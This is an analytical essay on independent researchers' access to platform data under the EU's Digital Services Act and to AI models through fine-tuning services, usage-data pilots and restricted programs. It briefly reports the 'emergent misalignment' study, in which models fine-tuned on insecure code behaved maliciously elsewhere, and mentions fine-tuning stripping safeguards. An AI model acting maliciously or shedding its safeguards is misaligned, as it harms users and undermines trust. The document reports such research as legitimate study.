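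The team blames itself for applying too soon, which seems harsh. Two of its members had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 should work, so they were better prepared than most. Coimisiún na Meán published its guidance for applicants in February 2026, the same month it rejected the team's application. If the team had reapplied the day after the rejection and waited another 80 working days, it would have had an answer in mid-June, about a year and a half after the election it wanted to study.

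Regulators have caused more of the delay so far than platforms, because a platform has nothing to amend or challenge until a regulator sends it a request. But platforms have made applications harder to write. The delegated act requires them to publish catalogues of the data they hold, and Weller called the existing ones superficial. Klinger and colleagues found meaningful information in only a few, and cited Meta's as a bad example and that of XNXX, a pornography site, as a better one. Researchers who have to guess what data exist will find it harder to justify asking for particular records. Providing that justification is one of the conditions Goanta and Iamnitchi failed to meet.

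Nobody yet knows how strongly the platforms will resist approved requests for data, so a doctoral student planning a project that needs non-public data would be safer with another way to finish it.

### Who gets public data

Access to public data has improved, but very unevenly. Klinger and colleagues collected acceptance rates published by TikTok and YouTube. TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025. YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61%.

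X was much less willing to grant access. Conference notes on Snurblog describe a tracker where researchers report their own experiences, in which about three-quarters of applications to X had failed. X took an average of 69 days to decide on 17 applications, compared with 32 days for 13 applications to TikTok and 13 days for three to YouTube. These samples are tiny, and people with a grievance are more likely to report it. But the tracker's acceptance rate for TikTok, about three-quarters, is close to the one TikTok published.

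Researchers who are granted access may still not get useful data. Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research API "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". In October 2025 the Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data.

Neither case had led to a final decision by May 2026. The Commission's list of enforcement results that month contained only a fine on X and the binding commitments it had accepted in June 2025 from AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site. The Commission reached its decision on X 17 months after its preliminary findings. At that pace, it would decide on Meta and TikTok around March 2027.

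### The fine on X

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about who was genuine, and its public archive of advertisements was hard to use. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of the fine to failures on researchers' access.

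The Commission's reasoning became public in January 2026, when the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released a partly redacted copy of the decision. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, summarized the parts about researchers. For five months after the duty began, X had no procedure for judging applications and approved none. It later told the Commission that three employees worked on applications part-time. X often left applicants without a reply for more than a month but demanded their answers within two weeks. It would ask for more information on one point and then reject the application on another.

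X accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024. That was the only month whose rate was legible in the released copy, but the figure has since circulated as X's general acceptance rate. Nine of the 31 applicants surveyed by Mimizuka and colleagues had succeeded, so X's rate was probably higher at other times.

The decision also helps researchers who want data from other platforms, because it shows how the Commission interprets paragraph 12. A platform may not reject applicants because they work outside the EU or have no institutional affiliation, and it may not charge them if it offers no free alternative. X had been directing rejected applicants to its paid API, although the access it offered under the DSA was equivalent to its $5,000-a-month plan. The decision therefore reverses part of the 2023 price rise, at least in principle and for research on risks in the EU.

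The Commission also found that X could not use its terms of service to ban qualified researchers from scraping public data. Researchers do not need X's permission first, though X may block them until they show that they qualify. This could do more to make access last than the rules on applications, because researchers who can lawfully scrape a site do not depend on the company to maintain an API. The Canadian team that lost CrowdTangle had to build its own scrapers, and a team studying risks in the EU could now build them with less fear of being sued.

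#### How long compliance takes

X had 90 working days to propose fixes for its advertising archive and researchers' access, according to the Commission's announcement as published by EU Reporter. The Commission accepted the plan on July 15, 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out. The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports that an outside auditor will check the measures.

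The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the plan as an important step towards more transparency. But MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) notes that the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had found it inadequate overall. The Commission promised to monitor X closely. Even if X meets the January 2027 deadline, it will have taken more than three years to comply with a duty that began in 2023.

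X and Elon Musk are also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The US government applied to join both cases in their support on September 24, 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The Commission replied the next day that it was ready to defend the fine in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

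If X wins, the Commission could lose the fine and its first formal ruling on fees and scraping. Article 40 would still apply, unless the court also found fault with the law. The General Court has rejected DSA challenges from Zalando, Amazon and, in October 2026, the pornography site Stripchat, according to Peers. Those cases were about whether the Commission was right to put the companies on its list, so they are weak evidence of how the court will judge a fine.

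### The Berlin case

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a nonprofit in Berlin, went to court for access to X's data without waiting for the Commission to act. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) gives the winning side's account. Daniela Alvarado Rincón works for DRI, and Simone Ruf and Jürgen Bering work for the Society for Civil Rights, a German group that helped bring the case.

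DRI had already sued X once, over data for a study of online debate and elections in Germany, and lost. It had asked for an interim order, a quick ruling that courts give only when a case cannot wait for an ordinary lawsuit. German courts usually expect applicants to act within a month or two of learning about the problem, and the regional court in Berlin found that DRI had waited too long. The court did accept that it had the power to hear the case, which X had disputed.

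DRI then planned a study of manipulation and foreign interference around Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026. This time it set X strict deadlines, and when X refused access, DRI went to court at once. A different judge of the same regional court decided that Berlin's courts had no jurisdiction after all. DRI appealed to the Higher Regional Court of Berlin, the first appeal court to consider Article 40.

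#### What the court decided

The appeal court first had to decide where researchers can sue. Under EU rules, people normally have to sue a company where it has its European base, which for X is Ireland. Few research budgets could cover the cost of litigation there. The rules make an exception for torts, which are wrongs done to another party outside a contract. The court classed X's refusal to provide data as a tort, so DRI could sue in Berlin.

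X also argued that only individuals can be "researchers" under the DSA, and that DRI was "an activist organization with political objectives". The court rejected both arguments, because the DSA does not restrict the term to individuals and other parts of Article 40 clearly cover organizations. X called DRI's data protection measures inadequate but did not say why, and the court was not persuaded. The court accepted that the study concerned a systemic risk and that six months of public posts, from January 1 to June 30, was a reasonable request.

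On February 17, 2026, less than two months before the election, the court ordered X to give DRI access to its public data through the API until June 30, with no limit on quantity. It is unclear how much data DRI received before the vote. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues published their account 17 days after the order and did not mention any delivery.

#### Why the right to sue matters

Meta had no obligation to the people who protested against closing CrowdTangle, so it could hear their objections and still close it on schedule. DRI was a single organization, but X had to justify its refusal to a judge who could overrule it, and then faced a binding order with a deadline.

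A complaint to a regulator doesn't settle a researcher's own request for public data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency explains that the Commission gives no opinion on individual refusals. It looks for a pattern in researchers' complaints and may then act against the company. Coimisiún na Meán cannot request public data for researchers. A complaint may therefore contribute to a fine that helps other people years later, while the person who complained still has no data.

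Lawsuits also have limits. DRI's access was for one project and ended after four and a half months. DRI won an interim order because an election was coming. A team that wants to track hate speech over ten years would struggle to show the same urgency and would probably need an ordinary lawsuit, which takes longer. X can also afford better lawyers than almost any researcher.

The right itself is not yet secure across the EU. Other German courts do not have to follow the Berlin ruling, though in practice they often do. Peers notes that courts have not made clear whether individuals can sue to enforce the DSA or must leave enforcement to the Commission. If the EU's highest court ruled that individuals cannot sue, researchers could only file complaints.

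### How strong is the case against the DSA?

Critics are right that access has been delayed. The DSA's defenders reply that the system is new and that first applicants always have a hard time. That was a good answer in spring 2026, when the earliest applications had only just reached their deadline, but it became weaker with every month that regulators approved nobody. The US research data centers also grew slowly, though Congress had not promised researchers access.

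The complaint that the DSA's purpose is too narrow is weaker. CELE's *Data Access for Researchers* objects that the focus on systemic risks limits what researchers can study and may push applicants to interpret the term creatively. The DSA does not give access to someone who wants to study an American election for its own sake. But the Commission's decision on X allows a study to collect posts about elections around the world if this helps to explain threats to European ones. It also accepts small and exploratory studies from many disciplines. US census researchers have produced excellent work under a similar restriction, which requires their projects to benefit the bureau. It is not yet clear whether national regulators will interpret the DSA's purpose as broadly for non-public data.

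Klinger and colleagues write that researchers must secure funding before they apply for non-public data, while funders want to see that a project has its data before they pay. However, the introduction to the delegated act allows an application to list funding that is still under evaluation, although a regulator may find such a project harder to judge.

The effect of political pressure is harder to assess. HIIG's *Between accusations of censorship and platform power* describes how opponents on both sides of the Atlantic call the DSA a "censorship law". That is a strange description of Article 40, the part about researchers, which does not make anyone remove a post. The data that X withheld were also available to any customer with $5,000 a month. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report more direct pressure: the House Judiciary Committee published the names of European disinformation researchers,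 and the United States has imposed sanctions on some people and organizations involved in enforcing the DSA. During the Berlin case, X's lawyers accused the researchers of trying to interfere in elections.

The pressure has not closed any route to data so far. The Commission fined X despite it and is defending the decision in court. It is less clear why the Commission accepted a plan that the national regulators' board considered inadequate. It may have wanted to avoid a larger fight with Washington, or it may have preferred an imperfect plan to several more months without one. The pressure may do more damage by discouraging individual researchers, who may be less likely to use their legal right to access X's posts if they fear being named by a congressional committee or refused entry to the United States.

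In the DSA's favor, Klinger and colleagues argue that no major industry had previously been legally required to share data with independent researchers. Drug companies, for instance, share trial records with outsiders through voluntary programs such as YODA. Klinger and colleagues also stress that a public authority now requests non-public data on the researcher's behalf, and they worry that academics will give up on the system too early. Their advice to keep applying makes sense for researchers as a group, because regulators and courts can only clarify the rules by deciding cases, but it is a lot to ask of a doctoral student with three years of funding.

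The penalties and court orders have already placed obligations on X that protest did not. In 2023 X could end free access with a week's notice and ignore the academics who objected. By 2026 a court had ordered it to supply data to one of them, and it had agreed to a plan for the rest, overseen by an auditor. The DSA has made it harder for platforms to refuse public data indefinitely, but access is still too slow for most projects to plan around.

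### The UK's power to make similar rules

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 could lead to a similar requirement. It allows ministers to make regulations requiring online services to give information to researchers who study online safety. Ministers do not have to use this power, and until they do, the Act does not require platforms to give researchers any information.

Researchers in the UK were still waiting for better access in September 2026. Gardener (2026) reports in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* that an expert group set up by Smart Data Research UK, a public funding program, found "significant barriers" to studying online harms. The group's report was meant to inform policy discussions still under way. Boutopoulou (2026), who led the writing of that report, points out in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that governments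 are introducing new protections for children online while independent researchers lack the data to check whether these protections work.

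## What model access have AI developers offered researchers, and how long has it lasted?

The best-known alignment studies of closed models by outside researchers relied on a fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold mainly to businesses. The service opened in August 2023 and will stop taking new training jobs in January 2027, after just over 40 months. AI developers have also run programs for researchers, but these have mostly offered credits, chat subscriptions or summaries of usage data. The clearest exception came in 2023, when OpenAI let a few academics fine-tune GPT-4.

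| Developer | Offer | Who could use it | Opened | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Codex, models for writing code | Trial users, later researchers only | 2021 | Closed |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 fine-tuning | Selected customers and academics | 2023 | Closed |
| OpenAI | Public fine-tuning API | Paying customers | August 2023 | Closed to newcomers, no new training after January 6, 2027 |
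| OpenAI | Researcher Access Program | Researchers | By February 2025 | Open, credits only |
| OpenAI | Trusted Access for Cyber | Security workers who pass checks | February 2026 | Running, with complaints of lost access |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Academics at selected institutions | July 2026 | Running |
| Anthropic | Usage-data pilot | Three research groups | Spring 2026 | Expansion undecided |
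| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude fine-tuning | Business customers | By May 2026 | On sale in May 2026 |
| Google | Gemini fine-tuning | Business customers | By May 2026 | On sale in May 2026 |

### Codex and a quick reversal

OpenAI began offering its Codex models, which write computer code, as a free, limited trial in 2021. On Monday, March 20, 2023, it announced that it would shut them down that Thursday. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reports a search that found 96 computer science preprints with Codex in their abstracts. Some may have mentioned Codex without depending on it, but the search also missed unfinished work and papers published elsewhere, so about a hundred affected papers is a reasonable guess.

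OpenAI told users to switch to GPT-3.5. This may have suited programmers, but it didn't help anyone check a published result. If repeating an experiment on GPT-3.5 gives a different result, nobody can tell whether the original paper was wrong or the new model behaves differently.

The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) reports the company's defense that Codex, unlike its widely available models, had been free and in a limited trial from the start. This defense, from spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick, fairly described what users had signed up for, but it hardly explains the three days' notice. After widespread criticism, chief executive Sam Altman announced that researchers would keep their access. He wrote, "We didn’t realize how much people liked this model," which suggests that OpenAI had closed Codex without knowing how many researchers were using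 it.

The protest achieved more than the campaign to save CrowdTangle, which did not delay its closure. Keeping an old model running for some academics was probably a minor concession for OpenAI, and Meta had stronger reasons to close CrowdTangle.

But researchers had to fill in a form to get access, and OpenAI decided whom to admit. AI Snake Oil complained that nobody knew who counted as a researcher or how long approval would take, and that OpenAI promised access only "for a limited period of time". In July 2023, OpenAI listed the main Codex model among those it would shut down on January 4, 2024. It did not explain why the list included a model it had already closed. The most likely explanation is that researchers' access ended on that date, after about nine months.

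AI Snake Oil also predicted problems with newer models, because OpenAI was then keeping each dated version for only three months. But OpenAI kept the March 2023 version of GPT-4 available until March 26, 2026, although only existing users had access after January 2024. Researchers who started early could therefore prompt the same leading model for three years.

### Fine-tuning for paying customers

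OpenAI's customers could fine-tune its GPT-3 models through an older service. On August 22, 2023, the company announced a replacement and said that every model trained on the old service would stop working after January 4, 2024. Customers who still needed a fine-tuned model had to train a new one from a different base model.

The replacement was the public API that alignment researchers later used. According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), it began with GPT-3.5, and by April 2024 thousands of organizations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI also predicted in the post that the vast majority of organizations would eventually develop customized models.

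OpenAI was more careful with GPT-4. *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) described an experimental program for fine-tuning GPT-4, to which active users of GPT-3.5 fine-tuning could apply as quality and safety improved. OpenAI warned that fine-tuning GPT-4 took more work than fine-tuning GPT-3.5 to produce a worthwhile improvement. That year it also gave access to some academics, including the computer scientists Jacob Steinhardt and Daniel Kang. Researchers could therefore work with a leading model, but only if OpenAI chose them.

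In August 2024, OpenAI opened training on the newer GPT-4o to every paying developer (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024), so researchers depended less on being chosen for access. Training cost $25 per million tokens (word fragments), so one pass through 6,000 examples of 400 tokens each would cost $60. OpenAI also gave every organization a million free training tokens a day for about the first month. It ran automated safety tests on the resulting models and monitored how people used them, but it did not ask customers for a research proposal.

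A graduate student could now buy better access than most academics had been able to get through the selective GPT-4 program. But OpenAI had not promised researchers that this access would continue.

The service also fell behind OpenAI's newest models before it began to close. The newest models that users could fine-tune, the GPT-4.1 family and the small reasoning model o4-mini, dated from April 2025. In spring 2026 OpenAI's public guides still listed no GPT-5 model for fine-tuning. Anyone using the service in May 2026 was studying models at least a year old, while OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5.

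### The wind-down

OpenAI closed training to new customers in May 2026 and to inactive customers in July. It will end all new training on January 6, 2027, eight months after it announced the wind-down.

In an email to developers, OpenAI said it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because newer models were better at following instructions and formats, and because writing a good prompt had become cheaper and faster than training. "We’re seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning," the company wrote (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*).

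That is a plausible reason for ending a business product. A company that wants tidy summaries of customer complaints doesn't care whether it gets them through training or prompting. But alignment researchers often need to train the model because they are studying the effects of training. The owl experiment, for example, would still require training even if the model followed instructions better.

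Some businesses still want to train models, too. Sawers cites Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss thinks a small group of firms is training models more than ever on their own hardware, while everyone else has moved to prompts and tools. Arize and Tessl, which published Sawers's article, both sell products for that second group, so they have an interest in this account. Still, it would explain how OpenAI could lose interest in a service that some people badly needed.

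The quoted email does not mention safety, but OpenAI may have had other reasons. Developers worry that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and testing every customer's model costs money. There is no good evidence on how much these concerns influenced OpenAI's decision.

#### Eight days

OpenAI assured customers that their fine-tuned models would keep working until it retired the base models, but that period has turned out to be short. The company has scheduled fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for removal on October 23, 2026, and fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" variants for removal on January 14, 2027. A researcher who trains a model on the last permitted day will have eight days to study it.

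After that, according to OpenAI's published schedules, no customers' fine-tuned models will remain on its standard API. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, and tells them to contact its sales team. A company whose product depends on the model might do that, but a university group would have to negotiate a price for something that used to cost tens of dollars.

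#### No announced exemption for researchers

Seven months after the May 2026 announcement, OpenAI has not publicly offered researchers an exemption. Its timetable applies to all customers, and the published terms of its research program don't mention fine-tuning rights. In 2023, by contrast, the company restored Codex for researchers soon after they complained.

OpenAI could still make private arrangements, as it did with GPT-4, but a researcher planning a grant application could not count on being offered one.

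### A study that depended on the service

Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for their insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, and called the effect they found "emergent misalignment". Co-author Owain Evans is research lead at Truthful AI, a nonprofit (Filan, 2025). An outside group like this could not have run the experiment without OpenAI's permission to train the model.

The service also let the researchers follow up quickly. The first paper came out in February 2025. Evans (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk dated April 23, that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1. OpenAI's name for that model includes the date April 14, so the team seems to have trained and tested it within about nine days.

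Evans also reported the effect in reasoning models, and in models that had not yet been trained on human preferences. The second finding makes it harder to attribute the behavior to a flaw in preference training. Evans thinks the insecure examples reward the model for acting maliciously in code, while nothing in the training pushes it to stay aligned elsewhere. Researchers could test this by mixing ordinary, helpful conversations into the insecure code and training again. Each version of that test needs a new training job, so researchers have until January 6 to run it on GPT-4o at OpenAI.

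| What someone might want to repeat | Who can do it | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-4o on insecure code at OpenAI | Customers who stayed active | January 6, 2027 |
| Question that model at OpenAI | The organization that trained it | January 14, 2027 |
| Question a GPT-4o model trained on Microsoft's cloud | Existing Microsoft customers | March 31, 2027 |
| Train one of the open Qwen models | Anyone with suitable computers | None |

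Researchers will still be able to repeat the Qwen experiments, which protects the basic finding. The figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will be harder to verify. If someone in 2028 suspects that the 50% rate in GPT-4.1 came from a quirk in how OpenAI's service trained models, they will probably have no way to check.

The deadline for newcomers came before the final dates. A group that had never fine-tuned a model at OpenAI had until May 2026 to start, at most fifteen months after the paper appeared in February 2025. That was enough time for a quick replication, but a student who joined a new lab in autumn 2026 would have been too late.

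### What the research programs include

Through its Researcher Access Program, OpenAI offers up to $1,000 in credits for its publicly available models, which researchers must spend within 12 months. The company reopened applications in February 2025 after changing the program. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants need an affiliation with a university, a research organization or a nonprofit that does research.

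The credits are useful for small studies. At GPT-4o's launch price, $1,000 would have covered 40 million training tokens, or about 16 passes through the hypothetical set of 6,000 examples, if OpenAI accepted the credits for training. But OpenAI reviews applications only four times a year and then takes four to six weeks to issue the credits, so a researcher who just misses a review can wait more than four months. Researchers cannot extend the credits or move them to a new university if they change jobs.

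The first topic on the program's list of suggestions is alignment, including how to bring a model's objectives closer to human preferences, "such as via design or fine-tuning". But a student who wins credits cannot use them to fine-tune models on OpenAI's service if their lab had never fine-tuned an OpenAI model before May 2026. The student can still use the credits for a great deal of other work, including large prompting studies.

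OpenAI has meanwhile become more generous to academics who want to use its products. In July 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which it plans to give free to 100,000 people, starting with 10,000 at a limited number of universities. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) describes the program as part of a $250 million initiative to support science. OpenAI also promises participants training and help from specialists. The program could be very useful to a chemist, for example, but it mostly gives researchers who study the model itself another way to send prompts.

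Sawers reported in May 2026 that Anthropic and Google still sold fine-tuning to business customers, for Claude through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock and for Gemini through Google's Vertex AI. He did not say which versions, so it is unclear whether researchers could fine-tune either company's best model this way. It is also unclear whether either company offers researchers better fine-tuning terms than other customers get.

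### Anthropic's usage-data pilot

In spring 2026 Anthropic tried giving outside researchers a different kind of access, to data about how people use its models. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data. Anthropic worked with the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group chose its own questions and analyzed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May.

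The researchers used Anthropic Insights, a tool that let them study the conversations without seeing them. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance a person is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the study. The tool then groups the answers into categories and gives the researcher the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Researchers get less detail this way than in Meta's clean room, where they can read posts, but the stricter limits are easy to justify because the conversations are much more private than public posts.

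The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work to Claude in more than half of conversations, although earlier research had suggested they mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. METR's early results suggest newer models save programmers more time. METR and the Oxford group were still writing up their work when Anthropic described the pilot.

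Anthropic's contracts allowed it to review the results for accuracy and for risks to users' privacy, its own confidential information, and details that could help people break its rules. The researchers could otherwise publish what they liked, including findings that were inconvenient for the company. A review for accuracy could let a company dispute results it dislikes, but there is no sign that Anthropic used it this way. Anthropic altered or removed some categories that described how people had got around its safeguards. These made up less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed and why.

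#### Slow and costly to run

Claude's answers depend on how a question is worded, and a poorly worded question can sort conversations into misleading categories. Anthropic's staff revise their questions many times over several weeks, but outside groups could not, because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review each time. The groups practiced on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with AI, where they could check the answers against the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic does, and some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on the real data.

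Anthropic has so far run the pilot once, with three groups. It says the pilot was slow by its own standards and took a lot of resources, and that both problems make it hard to expand. It had lawyers and privacy staff review each dataset, and Imperial College London audited the privacy protections. Anthropic has invited other researchers to register their interest but has not promised a second round.

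The results of the pilot may last longer than the program because Anthropic published the aggregate data from each project. Other researchers can reanalyze that data even if the company never admits another outside group. But they cannot use the conversations themselves to answer new questions or to check whether Claude sorted them correctly.

Alignment researchers can learn something from the pilot's data about how models behave with real users, but not how a model would behave if trained differently, so the pilot does not replace fine-tuning.

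### Access that depends on who is asking

Developers also restrict some model abilities to people they trust. A request to find weaknesses in a program can look the same whether the user wants to repair the program or attack it. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes how OpenAI addressed this problem by checking users' identities, which let approved people do security work that the company's monitors might otherwise block. Security researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only tier. OpenAI called the program a pilot and expected to change it as the company learned from the first participants.

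In August 2026 some users lost their access without warning. One wrote on OpenAI's forum that a cyber model called Daybreak Blue had disappeared after more than a month of normal use (*Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, 2026). According to this user, OpenAI's support staff blamed a technical issue affecting a limited number of people and advised applying again. The new check found the user ineligible, and support said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result.

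A second user reported the same loss on August 19. A third sent more than 20 messages and learned only that support could not change or explain the account's status.

Three anonymous complaints don't show how common this was, and people whose access works rarely post about it. OpenAI's explanation comes only from users who say they received it. But if the first account is accurate, a fault at OpenAI removed an approved user, and the company's staff couldn't undo it. A yearlong research project could fail for the same reason, even if OpenAI never decided to end the program.

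#### Limits from the US government

A government may also force a developer to withdraw access. In early June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that required Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its top models. Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

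Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had cleared. OpenAI described the restriction as voluntary. It had shown officials its plans, and they had asked it to start with a small group. The company gave the government customers' names and received feedback on them. It said it did not want this to become the usual way to release models and hoped to make Sol generally available within weeks.

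The restriction on Sol seems to have been short. By August, OpenAI was recommending the model to API customers as a replacement for older ones, which would make little sense if most of them could not use it. It is less clear how long the controls on Anthropic's models lasted.

Both restrictions came from worries about hacking, and a government might reasonably want time to examine a model that is unusually good at it. But Roytburg and Nolan report that critics objected to the process because it had no published criteria and no appeal. Researchers outside the United States are most at risk, because they could lose access to a model in the middle of a study even if its developer wanted them to continue.

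### What outsiders can still train

Microsoft is the main alternative for people who need to train an OpenAI model. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's developer blog, advertised Microsoft as the only company that would offer GPT-4o fine-tuning from April 2026. The post appeared in February, ten weeks before OpenAI announced the wind-down of its fine-tuning service. OpenAI kept the service open to existing customers after April, but the post suggests that Microsoft knew a change was coming.

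Microsoft promised existing customers that they could keep training GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 (its post gives the date as September 31), so this training may have stopped by now. It offered better terms for the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, which customers could train until Microsoft retired the base model. They could then run the trained models for another year. The March 31, 2026 deadline for new customers applied only to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

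If Microsoft has kept to those terms, a researcher who has missed OpenAI's deadlines may still be able to train GPT-4.1 there and have at least a year, rather than eight days, to study the result. But this is a commercial offer for an aging model, and the researcher would need to check that Microsoft's version behaves like the one in earlier studies.

The other main option for researchers is to use open-weight models instead of closed ones. Thinking Machines offers Tinker, a service that trains open-weight models on the company's own computers. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* explains how Tinker differs from OpenAI's service, where customers send in data but must use the training method OpenAI has programmed.

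With Tinker, the researcher first creates a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to the original model. The researcher then sends inputs and a formula for scoring the model's outputs, called a loss function. Tinker calculates how each extra weight should change to improve the score, and a separate command makes the changes. The researcher can repeat these steps as often as needed and prompt the model during training. Because users choose the loss function, they can build most common training methods themselves, including reinforcement learning. Training with a custom loss function is the most demanding kind of fine-tuning on Bucknall and Trager's list.

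Thinking Machines can also keep costs down because many users' LoRAs can share one copy of the large model. Redwood Research expected the service to make reinforcement learning experiments substantially easier for safety researchers. Redwood was not a neutral reviewer, since it had received early access in return for bug reports, but its description of the design does not depend on its favorable view of the service.

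Researchers who fine-tune an open-weight model on Tinker, Thinking Machines' service, can download the LoRA (the weights added in training) when they finish, whereas OpenAI keeps its customers' fine-tuned models. If Thinking Machines closed Tinker, a team that had saved both the LoRA and the open-weight model could still run the trained version and continue its study, but it would have to find its own computers.

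## Does the platform record predict the fate of research fine-tuning programs?

The platform closures give researchers good reason not to assume that fine-tuning access will last through a project of several years. They don't show how likely any particular program is to close, or when. The argument from platforms to AI developers goes like this:

1. A company that provides research access by choice ends it or cuts it back once the access costs the company more than it is worth.
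2. Outsiders can fine-tune closed models only because developers choose to let them.
3. During a long project, the costs are likely to overtake the benefits.
4. Researchers should therefore not rely on fine-tuning access for long projects.

### Do companies end access when it stops paying?

The platform record mostly predicts the fate of research fine-tuning programs. Twitter ended free access when it was short of money, and Medtronic withdrew its trial data after researchers stopped asking for them. Johnson & Johnson has kept sharing data through YODA, where demand is high and the risks are low.

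But knowing a company's motives is not enough to predict when it will act. Meta had lost interest in CrowdTangle by 2021, when it disbanded the team that supported it, but it kept the tool online until 2024, so someone who had judged its motives correctly could still have been wrong about the shutdown date by three years.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o in ChatGPT also fits the pattern. The company withdrew the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back for about six months because some subscribers asked for more time (OpenAI, 2026). It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, when, according to Tech Digest, only 0.1% of daily users still chose it. Even if ChatGPT had just 100 million daily users, that would be 100,000 people, probably far more than the number of alignment researchers who need an old model.

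### Who decides whether outsiders can train a model?

OpenAI chose to end its fine-tuning service, and Tessl reported that OpenAI would add no new models while winding the service down. Anthropic and Google could also stop offering Claude and Gemini for fine-tuning, subject to any promises they have made to existing customers.

The developer's consent may not be enough, though, because a government can forbid access that the developer wants to give. The US government did this in June 2026, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees, and the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time, so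 it shut both models off for everyone three days after releasing them.

The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and Fable returned on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. In more than 99% of cases, it blocked the technique that had worried officials, but it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. The system sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notified the user. A researcher who ran thousands of prompts and overlooked those notices could have mistaken Opus 4.8's answers for Fable's.

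A ban on using a model would also stop people from training it, even though the order did not single out fine-tuning. More interventions seem likely. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future releases. The second premise should therefore say that outside fine-tuning requires the developer's permission and, for the most capable models, may also require a government's.

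### How long does each model last?

A company can continue a fine-tuning program but shut down the model that a study depends on. OpenAI puts a date in the name of most model versions, and the time from that date to the shutdown is a fair estimate of how long each version lasts. The table uses OpenAI's announced shutdown dates.

| Model | Version date | Shutdown date | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
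| GPT-4 | June 13, 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-4o | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | April 1, 2027 | 17 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 17, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | 12 months |

The table somewhat exaggerates how quickly lifetimes are shrinking. It includes a model from March 2026 only if OpenAI has already decided to retire that model, so models of the same age that will last longer are missing. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 were both leading models when they came out, and GPT-5 will have lasted less than half as long as GPT-4.

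AI developers regularly replace the models that researchers study. Platform researchers rarely had this problem. For example, while Twitter's academic tier was open, a researcher could search the same archive of old tweets in the second year as in the first. The platform record therefore makes model access look more secure than it is, at least for anyone who needs one particular model.

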